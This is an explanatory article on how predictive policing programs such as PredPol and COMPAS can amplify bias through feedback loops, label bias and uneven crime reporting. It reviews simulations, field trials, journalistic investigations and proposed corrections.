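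Many programs instead send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. Northside has 6 records to Southside's 4, so it gets the first patrol, its lead grows, and it gets every patrol after that. Once officers have recorded 90 more crimes, Northside has 96 of the 100 records. If the program uses only recent data, Southside's 4 records eventually expire and the file shows no crime there.

If the true crime rates differ, patrols assigned in proportion to recorded crime also end up in one place. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 11 percent of its visits to Northside and 10 percent of its visits to Southside. Northside then has 52 percent of the crime (11 ÷ 21). But whatever share of the patrols Northside has, it produces a slightly larger share of the new records, which brings it more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually receives every patrol, however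 small the difference.

The theorem's long-run result can take a long time to appear. If the department retrains its program each year on that year's records alone, the ratio of Northside's records to Southside's grows by a factor of 1.1 a year. Starting from equal numbers of records, the ratio would take about 23 years to reach nine to one. A program that keeps all its old records would change far more slowly. When differences in crime are small, the starting imbalance in the records matters more in practice than the long-run result.

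Bias in officers' choices has the same kind of effect as a difference in crime, but a larger one. Suppose crime is equal, but officers record the same conduct 1.3 times as often in Northside, about the size of the gap in Florida speeding tickets. If the model is retrained every year, a starting ratio of 6 to 4 becomes 1.5 × 1.3⁵, or 5.6 to 1, after five years, and Northside has 85 percent of the records.

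### A correction for deployment

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and to discard more of them where patrols were more likely to go. With two areas, the program keeps each find with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other area. At the start, Northside has a 60 percent chance of a patrol, so the program keeps 40 percent of the crimes found there. It keeps 60 percent of those found in Southside. If a visit to either area turns up a crime with probability *c*, the two areas add records at these rates:

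Northside: 0.6 × *c* × 0.4 = 0.24*c*

Southside: 0.4 × *c* × 0.6 = 0.24*c*

The rates are equal however patrols are split, so half of the new records come from each area. The original 6 and 4 matter less and less. After 90 more records, Northside's expected share is 51 percent, and it keeps moving towards 50. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to answers from people they were more likely to interview.

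If officers record the same conduct 1.3 times as often in Northside as in Southside, the rates become 0.24 × 1.3*c* in Northside and 0.24*c* in Southside, so Northside's share of new records is 1.3 ÷ 2.3, or 56.5 percent. The correction stops the bias from growing but does not remove it, because the patrol log does not show the conduct that officers in Southside do not record.

The correction also requires some patrols in every area. If Northside gets every patrol, its chance of a patrol is 100 percent, so the program discards everything found there and receives nothing from Southside. A department would have to send some officers to areas with low forecasts and record each area's chance of a patrol. Officers who leave their assigned routes would make the recorded chances wrong.

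Crime reports from the public weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime records, because they are recorded regardless of where police patrol. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*, a 2024 paper, cites research in which victims or witnesses made about 80 percent of reports and police on the scene made about 6 percent.

 

Reports also depend partly on officers' choices, since an officer still decides whether to record a complaint as a crime. The same paper describes how police in Kensington tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents.

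Suppose the program gives equal weight to crimes that patrols find and crimes that the public reports, crime is equal, and victims in both areas report it equally often. Officers again record conduct 1.3 times as often in Northside. If Northside gets a share *x* of the patrols, then in each round it gains 0.5 from the public and 0.65*x* from patrols, while Southside gains 0.5 and 0.5(1 − *x*). The share stops changing when:

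*x* = (0.5 + 0.65*x*) ÷ (1.5 + 0.15*x*)

This gives 53.7 percent. The table shows where Northside's share of new records ends up under each rule when crime is equal and the starting file is 6 and 4.

| Rule | Officers treat both areas alike | Officers record 1.3 times as often in Northside |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow recorded shares | 60% on average | 100% |
| Patrols always go to the higher count | 100% | 100% |
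| Patrols follow recorded shares, with the correction | 50% | 56.5% |
| Patrols follow recorded shares, with public reports at equal weight | 50% | 53.7% |
| Public reports and the correction together | 50% | 51.5% |

The loop adds little to Northside's share of the file when the file includes public reports. If patrols split evenly between the areas, officers' choices alone would give Northside 52.4 percent, and the loop raises that to 53.7 percent. The correction lowers the share to 51.5 percent because it discards many of the patrols' finds, which makes public reports a larger part of the file. The loop has a much larger effect in drug files, which consist mostly of what officers found.

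Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. PredPol's method comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. Its forecast for area *r* on day *t* is:

forecast = *μ* + sum over past crimes of *θω*e^(−*ω* × days since the crime)

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *θ* is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. With *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1, for example, a recorded crime adds 0.018 to the next day's forecast and 0.001 to the forecast a month later, while an unrecorded crime adds nothing.

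In simulations of drug crime in Oakland, California, PredPol's forecasts swung widely from run to run and did not settle on the areas' estimated shares of drug use. With a correction that filtered the program's input data but left the program itself unchanged, the forecasts fluctuated around those shares. But the test assumed that officers found crime at its true rate, so it covered the effects of deployment and not of officers' choices. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without that assumption.

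### Scores for individuals

Person-based prediction can go wrong even without a feedback loop. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups of 10,000 will offend over the next two years, and police arrest 30 percent of the offenders in the first group and 39 percent in the second. The files will show 600 arrests in the first group and 780 in the second, or 6 percent and 7.8 percent of the members. A program trained on arrests will rate the second group as 1.3 times as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate. This is label bias, which occurs when the outcome a program is trained to predict is recorded with an error that differs between groups.

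If the developers wait two years and compare the scores with new arrests, they will find no error. The program will have predicted arrest rates of 6 and 7.8 percent, and police will have arrested 6 and 7.8 percent. Statisticians call such a program calibrated because people with the same score have the same arrest rate, whichever group they belong to.

People with the same score offend at different rates in the two groups. Among people with a score of 12 percent, 40 percent of the first group will offend (0.12 ÷ 0.30), compared with 31 percent of the second (0.12 ÷ 0.39). A judge who detains everyone with a score of at least 12 percent will detain members of the second group whose chance of offending is 31 percent and release members of the first whose chance is 39 percent. Past arrests, if the program uses them, are distorted in the same way, since ten earlier offences produce an average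 of three arrests in the first group and 3.9 in the second.

The difference between 30 and 39 percent could come from deployment, with more patrols where the second group lives, or from officers who arrest its members and only warn others. The urn correction is hard to apply here because a department can log the chance that it sent a patrol to a street, but not the chance that it would have caught a particular person.

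Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculated how much label bias it would take to overturn conclusions about the fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The tool's fairness has been disputed since 2016, when ProPublica reported that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Defenders of the tool replied that it was calibrated, but they also judged it by rearrests.

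Fogliato and colleagues assumed that the records included every Black defendant who reoffended but missed some white defendants who did. If 7 percent of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, COMPAS would fail a standard test of calibration regardless of which defendants they were. It could fail at 4 percent, depending on their scores. It would fail a second test with only 20 undetected reoffenders if they had all scored 8 out of 10. The tool would then be underestimating white defendants' risk relative to that of Black defendants.

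Label bias can also make a fair score look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues used sentencing data from Pennsylvania to build a score that seemed to overrate the risk of white offenders. The score could have been fair to both groups if police had missed 1,001 of the white offenders who reoffended, about 7 percent of them. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might have made the tool less fair as a predictor of crime.

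These figures show how fragile the tests are, not how biased the tools are, because the calculation gives undetected reoffenders whichever scores would change the results most. Their actual scores are unknown. Fogliato and colleagues also note that the limited evidence on violent crime suggests police catch offenders of different races at similar rates, which matches the victim survey figures. Label bias is therefore a greater concern in scores that predict any arrest, since most arrests are for low-level offences.

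### Drug records in Oakland

In the best-known simulation, from *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) created a synthetic population with Oakland's demographic make-up and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, as in other areas.

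Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents, and at people of other races 1.5 times as often, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups.

This result does not depend on a feedback loop, because the program was only projecting the old records forward. Those records reflect both where police were deployed and what officers chose to do, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Lum and Isaac tested the loop in a second simulation, which added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the program sent patrols. The program's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in those places. The 20 percent was an assumption, and the simulation left out any deterrent effect of the patrols.

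Critics objected that estimates based on where drug users live are a poor benchmark because people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that research finds most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession. The objection is still partly valid, since officers record possession where they stop people, but it could hardly explain a 200-fold gap.

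PredPol also said it did not use drug offences or arrests to make its forecasts. Lum answered that crime reports are skewed too, and that a federal forecasting contest had asked entrants to predict drug crime from police data. The Oakland study is good evidence of what a program would do with drug records, but not of what any department's program did.

### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether leaving out arrests solves the problem. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a 2014 survey that asked residents of 19 districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Between 13 and 33 percent of victims had told the police, depending on the district. A program similar to PredPol learned only from the reported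 crimes and picked the 50 square kilometres with the highest forecasts each day.

The program picked 20 percent of the correct number of hotspots in Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported crimes, and 126 percent in Kennedy, where 28 percent did. An area in Rafael Uribe Uribe, which like Usaquén had little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to qualify as a hotspot.

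Sending patrols only to the areas with the highest forecasts magnifies errors in the records, because an area whose forecast falls by 40 percent can drop below the cut-off and lose all its patrols. Usaquén's reporting rate was a little over half the district average of 22.7 percent, but it lost four-fifths of its hotspots.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate restored roughly the right number of hotspots per district but often put them in the wrong places, because reporting also varies within a district. A department would need to survey each small area separately to fix this, and few have reporting rates even for whole districts.

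The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest. The survey did not include race, but American research that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported assaults by Black offenders on Black victims more often than assaults involving any other racial pairing (44 percent, against 25 to 33 percent). A program trained on assault reports might therefore send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods because residents there call the police more, even without any perceived threat. Police conduct can also reduce reporting. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods reported far fewer crimes after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

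The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, because patrols do not affect the records. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) added one, with police discovering 80 to 100 percent of crimes in hotspots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. The researchers ran the simulation with 105 combinations of these rates and the size of the area each patrol affects. On average, a measure of how unevenly the program over-policed districts rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end.

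The discovery rate outside hotspots explained 69 percent of the variation between combinations, while the rate inside them explained 5 percent. The more crime police discovered outside hotspots, the less the unevenness grew. This agrees with the urn model, in which the worst outcome comes from never visiting the area with the lower count. It also suggests that departments would gain more from keeping some patrols in quiet areas than from restraining patrols in busy ones, at least if the assumed rates are realistic.

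### Baltimore, and why the cities differ

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hotspot policing, an older method that maps past crimes and sends officers to the densest areas. One hotspot map used a month of data and another used a year or more. Each method allocated 40 or 400 officers across Baltimore for 300 days from January 2019. The simulations used either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, with or without reports from the public. With the two officer numbers, this made eight settings. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, so on average two officers detected 75 percent of crimes and three detected 87.5 percent.

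PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. In six, it had the smallest racial gap in police numbers relative to recorded crime. However, its gaps widened faster than under the hotspot maps on most measures. The unevenness between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the map covering a longer period. The racial gap in the share of police, though, changed fastest under the one-month map.

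Whether the bias fell mainly on white or Black neighbourhoods depended on which crimes the simulation used. When it used all crimes, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the places PredPol over-policed, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. When it used only aggravated assaults, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and nearly all the over-policed places were Black. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Some racial gaps narrowed, but only where patrols were moving from neighbourhoods of one race to those of the other, so a longer run might have opened a gap in the opposite direction.

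The simulations in the three cities were different enough that their results do not conflict.

| | Oakland | Bogotá | Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Drug crimes | Simulated victim reports | All crimes, or aggravated assaults |
| Benchmark | Drug use estimated from a survey | Simulated true crime | The police records themselves |
| Patrols add records | In one test only | No | Yes |
| Officers' choices | Already part of the records | No role | The same everywhere |
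| Areas with too many patrols | Non-white and poor | Those where victims report more | White for all crimes, Black for assaults |

What a study can show about bias in police records depends most on the benchmark it compares them with. Lum and Isaac could find bias in Oakland's drug records because they had a measure of drug use that did not come from the police. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's records as the true count of crime, so they counted any past bias in the records as crime and could not detect it. They also assumed that officers were equally likely to detect a crime in every neighbourhood. Their study therefore shows that deployment amplifies the pattern in the records, but not whether that pattern was fair to begin with.

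The type of crime explains most of the remaining difference between Oakland and Baltimore. Oakland's drug records depended heavily on where officers looked. Most of Baltimore's records concern offences with victims, such as theft, which may be common in shopping and nightlife districts where many residents are white. A feedback loop adds patrols wherever the count of recorded crime is already high, whatever the race of the residents.

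A predictive model can produce hotspots even where crime has no pattern. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crimes occurred at random across a city. PredPol produced clear hotspots within 48 days, but none formed when patrols did not add to the data. This is what the urn model predicts for areas with equal crime.

Few simulations have varied officers' choices. In one also described by Semsar and colleagues, the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes in a data set to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. Downgrading had to be substantial before it noticeably changed PredPol's estimates, while upgrading did so at 10 percent. But Brantingham measured changes in the program's internal parameters, and the Bogotá results show that a moderate error in the records can still move most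 of an area's patrols.

The two points of entry may also affect each other. Semsar and colleagues note that officers tend to be more vigilant when they enter an area that a program has flagged. Suppose officers record conduct 1.3 times as often in whichever of Northside and Southside has the higher forecast. Even with the urn correction, Northside would settle at about 56.5 percent of the records, and officers would keep recording its residents more often for the same conduct, only because the file happened to start with 6 records from Northside and 4 from Southside.

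### Other attempts to remove the bias

*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 attempt by George Mohler and colleagues to change the forecasts directly. Their method penalises a program when a racial group's share of patrols differs from its share of the population. It achieved equal patrol rates but made the forecasts less accurate. It also assumes that each group needs patrols in proportion to its numbers. If Black residents were 30 percent of a city and 50 percent of its assault victims, the method would steer protection away from them, as police already do according to the benign neglect hypothesis.

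Einarsson and colleagues instead removed information that could stand in for race. They worked on ResourceRouter, a patrol program sold by SoundThinking, which employs two of the five authors. Their procedure measures how much each input contributes to the forecast and how strongly it correlates with an area's racial make-up. It deletes the inputs that score too high on both and retrains the program, repeating this for up to five rounds. It most often deleted the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and household income.

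In tests with data from four police agencies, the forecasts were about as accurate after the procedure as before. However, the researchers had added extra census figures to the program's usual inputs so the procedure would have more to remove. Deleting information the program did not normally use is an easier test than deleting information it relied on.

Accuracy may also have stayed the same because many of ResourceRouter's roughly 150 inputs overlap. Without the poverty rate, the program may get the same information from past calls to the police and send patrols to the same streets. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They measured accuracy against calls for service, which depend less on officers' choices than arrests do but still depend on who phones the police. Deleting inputs does not correct errors in the outcome the program learns to predict.

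*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) has the more modest aim of finding suspicious records without correcting them. The method groups areas whose crime records have similar patterns and flags any area that departs from its group. It does not estimate how much crime is missing. It might catch one district that suddenly stopped recording burglaries, but if police had over-recorded drug crime in every Black neighbourhood for decades, those neighbourhoods would resemble one another, so none would stand out.

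## Predictive systems in use

In simulations, officers go where a program sends them, and whatever they find there is added to the police records. In practice, some departments have paid for a program and ignored it, and hardly any will release logs of where their patrols went, so there are few good studies of deployed systems. None of these studies measures perceived threat. Group threat theory is relevant to these systems because of the records they learn from. If fear of a minority helped to produce a department's records, a program that learns from them reproduces some of that effect, whatever the officers now using it feel.

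Most of the evidence concerns PredPol. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigated the program. For each shift, PredPol marks squares about 500 feet on a side, roughly a city block, and the company advised officers to spend their spare time on shift inside them.

### The Los Angeles trial

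Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department gave their patrol officers a daily map with 20 such boxes. A random draw each day decided whether officers got a map made by the algorithm behind PredPol or one made by a crime analyst from the division, and officers did not know which. Both maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on 249 algorithm days with arrests on 261 analyst days. The table adds up their counts for the three divisions, which they adjusted for the unequal numbers of algorithm and analyst days in one division.

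| | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino share | 39.6% | 34.4% |

The ethnic make-up of arrests across the divisions was almost the same under both maps, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). But only about 6 percent of arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes. Even if all 326 people arrested there had been Black, the Black share for the divisions would have risen by less than three percentage points. The division totals are therefore an insensitive test for an effect of the boxes.

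Police made twice as many arrests inside the mapped boxes under the algorithm's maps as under the analysts' maps, and the Black share of those arrests was higher. The difference in share could be due to chance (p = 0.40), but the numbers are small. In Southwest, the division with the most Black arrestees, the Black share of box arrests was 70 percent under the analysts' maps and 76 percent under the algorithm's. The usual margin of error on that gap runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

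Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling in arrests to recorded crime, which was also about twice as high in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar under both maps in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third. This explanation is reasonable for burglary, but their crime count covers every type of recorded offence, including drug offences, for which the ratio does not measure how hard officers searched.

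Even a much larger trial of this design could not show that the arrests were fair. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people in a division commit the same offence, and that officers arrest 39 of the Black offenders and 30 of the white ones, whichever map they carry. Black people would then make up 56.5 percent of arrests on both algorithm days and analyst days, so the trial would find no difference, although an unbiased force would have produced 50 percent. Randomising the map isolates its effect on arrests, but the trial cannot detect bias common to both kinds of day. Both had the same officers and laws, and the analysts could use the same past records as the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study gives no guidance on whether arrests are systematically biased.

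On both kinds of day, the department also told officers that the boxes were the places with the highest risk of crime on their shift, whoever had drawn the map. If that warning makes officers more suspicious of the people there, it did so under both maps. No deployment study comes closer to examining perceived threat, and nobody asked the officers how they felt.

The trial also does not test the feedback loop between patrols and records. It lasted less than eight months in each division, and an arrest on an algorithm day went into the same files that analysts consulted the next morning. It counted only arrests, not stops or searches. In the published version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of it. That is a reason to want independent replication, though anyone can check the counts.

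### The case for forecasting

Without a forecast, police decide where to patrol by habit, a supervisor's hunch or an analyst's map, any of which may be more prejudiced than a formula. The main evidence that a formula can do better comes from a Los Angeles trial, which Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* along with a second trial in Kent, England. The Los Angeles algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did. When patrols spent an average amount of time in the mapped areas, crime fell by 7.4 percent under the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent under the analysts'.

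CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, describes the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant improvement on the analysts' maps. But the 2018 paper, which shares two authors with the original, reports that the algorithm's reduction differed reliably from zero but not from the analysts' reduction. There is fair evidence that the algorithm found more crime than the analysts did, and weaker evidence that it prevented more.

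*Abolition by Algorithm*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, takes the defence much further. It proposes using machine learning to withdraw police from wherever they prevent little crime, and estimates that this could end at least 40 percent of street stops without raising crime. The estimate comes from tests of models, not from a city that tried it. Still, a department can use a forecast to send fewer officers to a neighbourhood as well as more.

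The best independent study, Jabri's draft paper *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), compares patrols with no patrols instead of comparing two maps. Jabri obtained PredPol data from a large American jurisdiction on condition of not naming it. In November 2019 the police there added home and commercial burglary to the crimes they wanted forecast, which changed the boxes on the map. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received with boxes of the same kind that they never saw, controlling for recent crime in each.

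Serious property and violent crime was about 30 percent lower in the boxes that officers received, and it did not seem to move to neighboring squares. A second method estimated a 64 percent drop, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. There was no log of patrols, but Jabri infers from a rise in gunfire reports in the boxes that officers did visit them.

The racial results are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. In the boxes officers received, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, while arrests of Black people did not fall in proportion. When Jabri included the surrounding squares, a racial gap of that size would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if there were no real disparity. Weaker evidence suggested that traffic incidents rose and that the extra traffic arrests were mostly of Black people. Arrests for serious property crime showed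 no clear disparity. Jabri interprets the pattern as unequal enforcement that gets worse when police flag a place. For violence, the gap comes mainly from fewer white arrests, so patrols may instead have deterred white offenders more. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the Los Angeles officers had a map of boxes to patrol every day.

Jabri's findings also show that patrols can deter crime, which the simulations leave out. Suppose Northside and Southside each have 100 burglaries a month, but the program sends the month's patrols to Northside because its file is longer. If patrols deter 30 percent of burglaries, Northside has 70 the next month and Southside still has 100. A program that learns only from the latest month will then send the patrols to Southside, and back to Northside the month after, so the loop corrects itself. Gunfire reports and traffic offences instead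 rose where patrols went, as the simulations assume. Whether a feedback loop grows or dies out therefore depends on which crimes a department feeds into the program.

### Where PredPol sent police

*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts made for 38 American police agencies over nearly three years. Reporters found the forecasts on an unsecured server, through a link on the Los Angeles police website, and downloaded them in June 2020 and January 2021. They ranked each jurisdiction's census block groups, which have about 1,600 residents on average, by number of forecasts, and compared the top and bottom 5 percent with the whole jurisdiction. The table gives the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where a group's share of residents in these block groups was above its jurisdiction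 average.

| | Areas with most forecasts | Areas with fewest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

If the forecasts were unrelated to race, each cell would contain roughly half the jurisdictions. The pattern is clear for white residents and more modest for the others. Within the typical jurisdiction, forecasts correlated with a group's numbers at 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. The correlation was 0.27 for households earning under $45,000, so the forecasts followed poverty at least as closely as race. The pattern did not hold in ten jurisdictions, in some because the boxes covered shopping-centre car parks and main roads in well-off white areas.

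The disparity is in the same direction as in the simulation of Oakland's drug records and in one that PredPol's founders ran. In 2018 they calculated that in Indianapolis their algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The same study proposed adding a penalty for unequal patrols to the algorithm, which would make it somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

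MacDonald called the leaked data erroneous and incomplete. He said that one Texas department had doubled up its shifts and received extra forecasts, and that about 20 departments' files included test reports from after their contracts ended. The Markup had already removed those test reports. As for the disparities, MacDonald said that the software holds no information about who lives where, and that areas with more boxes got them because their residents reported more crime.

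The Markup's analysis of the leaked forecasts compares them with the resident population, so it cannot rule out that a poor neighbourhood gets more than its share of forecast boxes because it has more than its share of burglaries. The analysis does show that the forecasts were related to race even though race was left out of the inputs. In all 11 places that released arrest data, the areas with the most forecasts already had more arrests per resident than the rest of the jurisdiction.

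### What victim reports remove and leave

PredPol's main defence was that it used crime "as reported to the police by the victims themselves", as MacDonald put it, not arrests. He said the company also told clients to leave out drug offences and anything else that depends on an officer's discretion. This removes the most skewed records, since the number of recorded burglaries and car thefts does not rise merely because a patrol is looking for them.

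Four agencies asked PredPol to forecast drug crime despite advice against it. One of them, Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 such forecasts, and its police chief did not recall being told not to request them. Departments also set up an automatic feed of crime reports. Police and outside experts told The Markup that the feed included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public.

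Police in Elgin, Illinois, made 121 arrests in under three years at Buena Vista, a low-income housing complex. Many were for domestic abuse, but others were for old warrants or for trespassing by people the complex had banned. Elgin's deputy police chief said that the crime prediction software, PredPol, used these incidents as well as emergency calls. PredPol forecast crime at Buena Vista 2,900 times in 29 months, compared with 154 times in a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy chief said police were at the complex so often because of programmes aimed at it, not because of the software. The department's own policy therefore helped to create the records that made the place look dangerous.

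Police records with no officer-initiated entries would still depend on who calls the police. Federal surveys suggest that in 2020 the police heard about only two in five violent crimes and fewer than one in three property crimes. People earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less, and white victims of violence reported less often than Black or Latino victims. These differences alone would skew forecasts towards poor and minority areas, just as forecasts in the simulation of Bogotá were skewed towards the districts that reported most. Whether this counts as bias is debatable, since people who phone the police usually want them to come. Calls from people who mistook a stranger for a burglar out of fear are different, but the records do not separate them from other calls.

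### Forecasts that nobody followed

The feedback loop also depends on officers following the forecasts, and the evidence that they did is patchy. In the 11 places with arrest data, police made arrests in an area at about the same rate whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. The Los Angeles police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast areas they visited, and more than an hour at some.

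Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only one of the 38 agencies to release a usable log. It recorded officers inside 129 of 23,760 forecast boxes, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) quotes a police captain as saying, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The company's website, meanwhile, quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes.

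A department that ignores its forecasts provides a good test of their accuracy, because patrols sent in response cannot have deterred the predicted crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) matched ten months of unpatrolled forecasts to crime reports by place, shift and type of crime. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 percent) matched a report. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 percent. The forecasts predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types they covered. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not reply to questions about these findings.

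The Markup concludes that the program did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which seems too harsh for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 squares of the size The Markup used for matching. It had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults over the period, so a randomly chosen square and shift had about a 0.05 percent chance of containing one. The forecasts for those crimes were right 0.6 percent of the time, about twelve times as often, and the burglary forecasts were right two or three times as often as random guesses. But police don't choose where to patrol at random. Elgin's police chief wrote in a master's thesis that her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. A fair test would compare the forecasts with predictions by people like them, as in Los Angeles.

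A forecast can be twelve times as accurate as chance and still be wrong 99 times in 100. An officer who followed Plainfield's robbery forecasts would have visited about 180 boxes for each one with a reported crime, and would usually have been there at a different hour. On the other visits, the officer could have noticed other offenses. At an apartment complex in Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol forecast assaults 3,276 times in 614 days, though the doubled shifts inflated that figure. Police made 31 arrests there. Four were for assault or domestic violence, and most of the rest were for outstanding warrants or drug possession. Nobody knows whether the forecasts brought the officers there. If they did, forecasts based on victims' reports would have added drug arrests to police records, which might then be used to train another program.

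Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the patrol program ResourceRouter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the forecasting code.

### Scores for people and alerts for cars

Arrest data is harder to avoid in programs that score individuals, because police know most offenders only through an arrest. The dispute over COMPAS is the standard example. ProPublica counted a defendant as a reoffender if police booked that person into jail for a new offence within two years, so label bias would affect both its figures and those of the tool's defenders.

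Some police forces have built lists of people they predict will be involved in crime. In Chicago, an algorithm rated how likely people were to shoot someone or be shot. The Chicago Sun-Times found in 2017 that 85 percent of those with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violence. This disparity does not prove the list wrong, since police learn of most shootings and a large majority of Chicago's victims are Black. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, is a clearer case of a program producing its own records. Its deputies made more than 12,500 visits to people it had forecast would offend. At least one in ten of those people were minors, many with only one or two previous arrests. Each visit gave deputies a chance to find an offence they would not otherwise have seen.

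The newest American example is a US Border Patrol system that the Associated Press described in November 2025. A network of cameras reads licence plates far beyond the border, and an algorithm flags cars whose routes look suspicious. Agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for speeding, a missed turn signal or something hanging from the mirror. The Border Patrol's parent agency says it uses the cameras to disrupt criminal networks and follows strict policies.

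Local officers record a stop that began with a federal alert as an ordinary traffic stop, which researchers treat as the officer's own decision. If Hispanic drivers use the flagged routes more often, the local department's stops will look biased even if its officers ignore race. Without a list of the alerts, outsiders cannot separate the stops that alerts prompted from those that officers chose to make.

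### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, police forecasting is common, but there is little evidence about its effects. Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 police forces that had used programs to forecast where crime would happen, and 11 that had used them to assess individuals. It argued that the programs' data come from policing that already singles out Black and poor communities. The study of West Midlands searches supports part of that argument, since officers there searched Black people well out of proportion to their share of the local population. Amnesty's count does not show how any of these programs changed who was stopped. The National Police Chiefs' Council defended putting officers where people report the most crime.

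The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviews 62 British studies, mostly published between 2011 and 2021, that police forces could use to anticipate their workload. It tested no deployed system. It rates the evidence for ethnic composition as a predictor "good", but the rating reflects how many analyses there are, not whether they agree, and the review calls the findings inconsistent. Some studies link a larger minority population to more violent crime, while one found the opposite in London and no link in South Yorkshire. A developer who looked only at the ratings might take them as a reason to include ethnicity in a model.

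The review defines demand as events that require police action, which treats the police as responding to crime that exists without them. But its introduction notes that recorded drug offences rose in spring 2020, during the first Covid lockdown, because police were more active on quieter streets. A model trained on those months would have forecast a rise in demand that the police had created.

The European Union has the strictest legal limits on predictive systems. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Under the Act's preamble, characteristics such as nationality, place of residence and type of car should not be enough for such a prediction. The ban would cover a program that rated someone as dangerous only because they lived in Northside.

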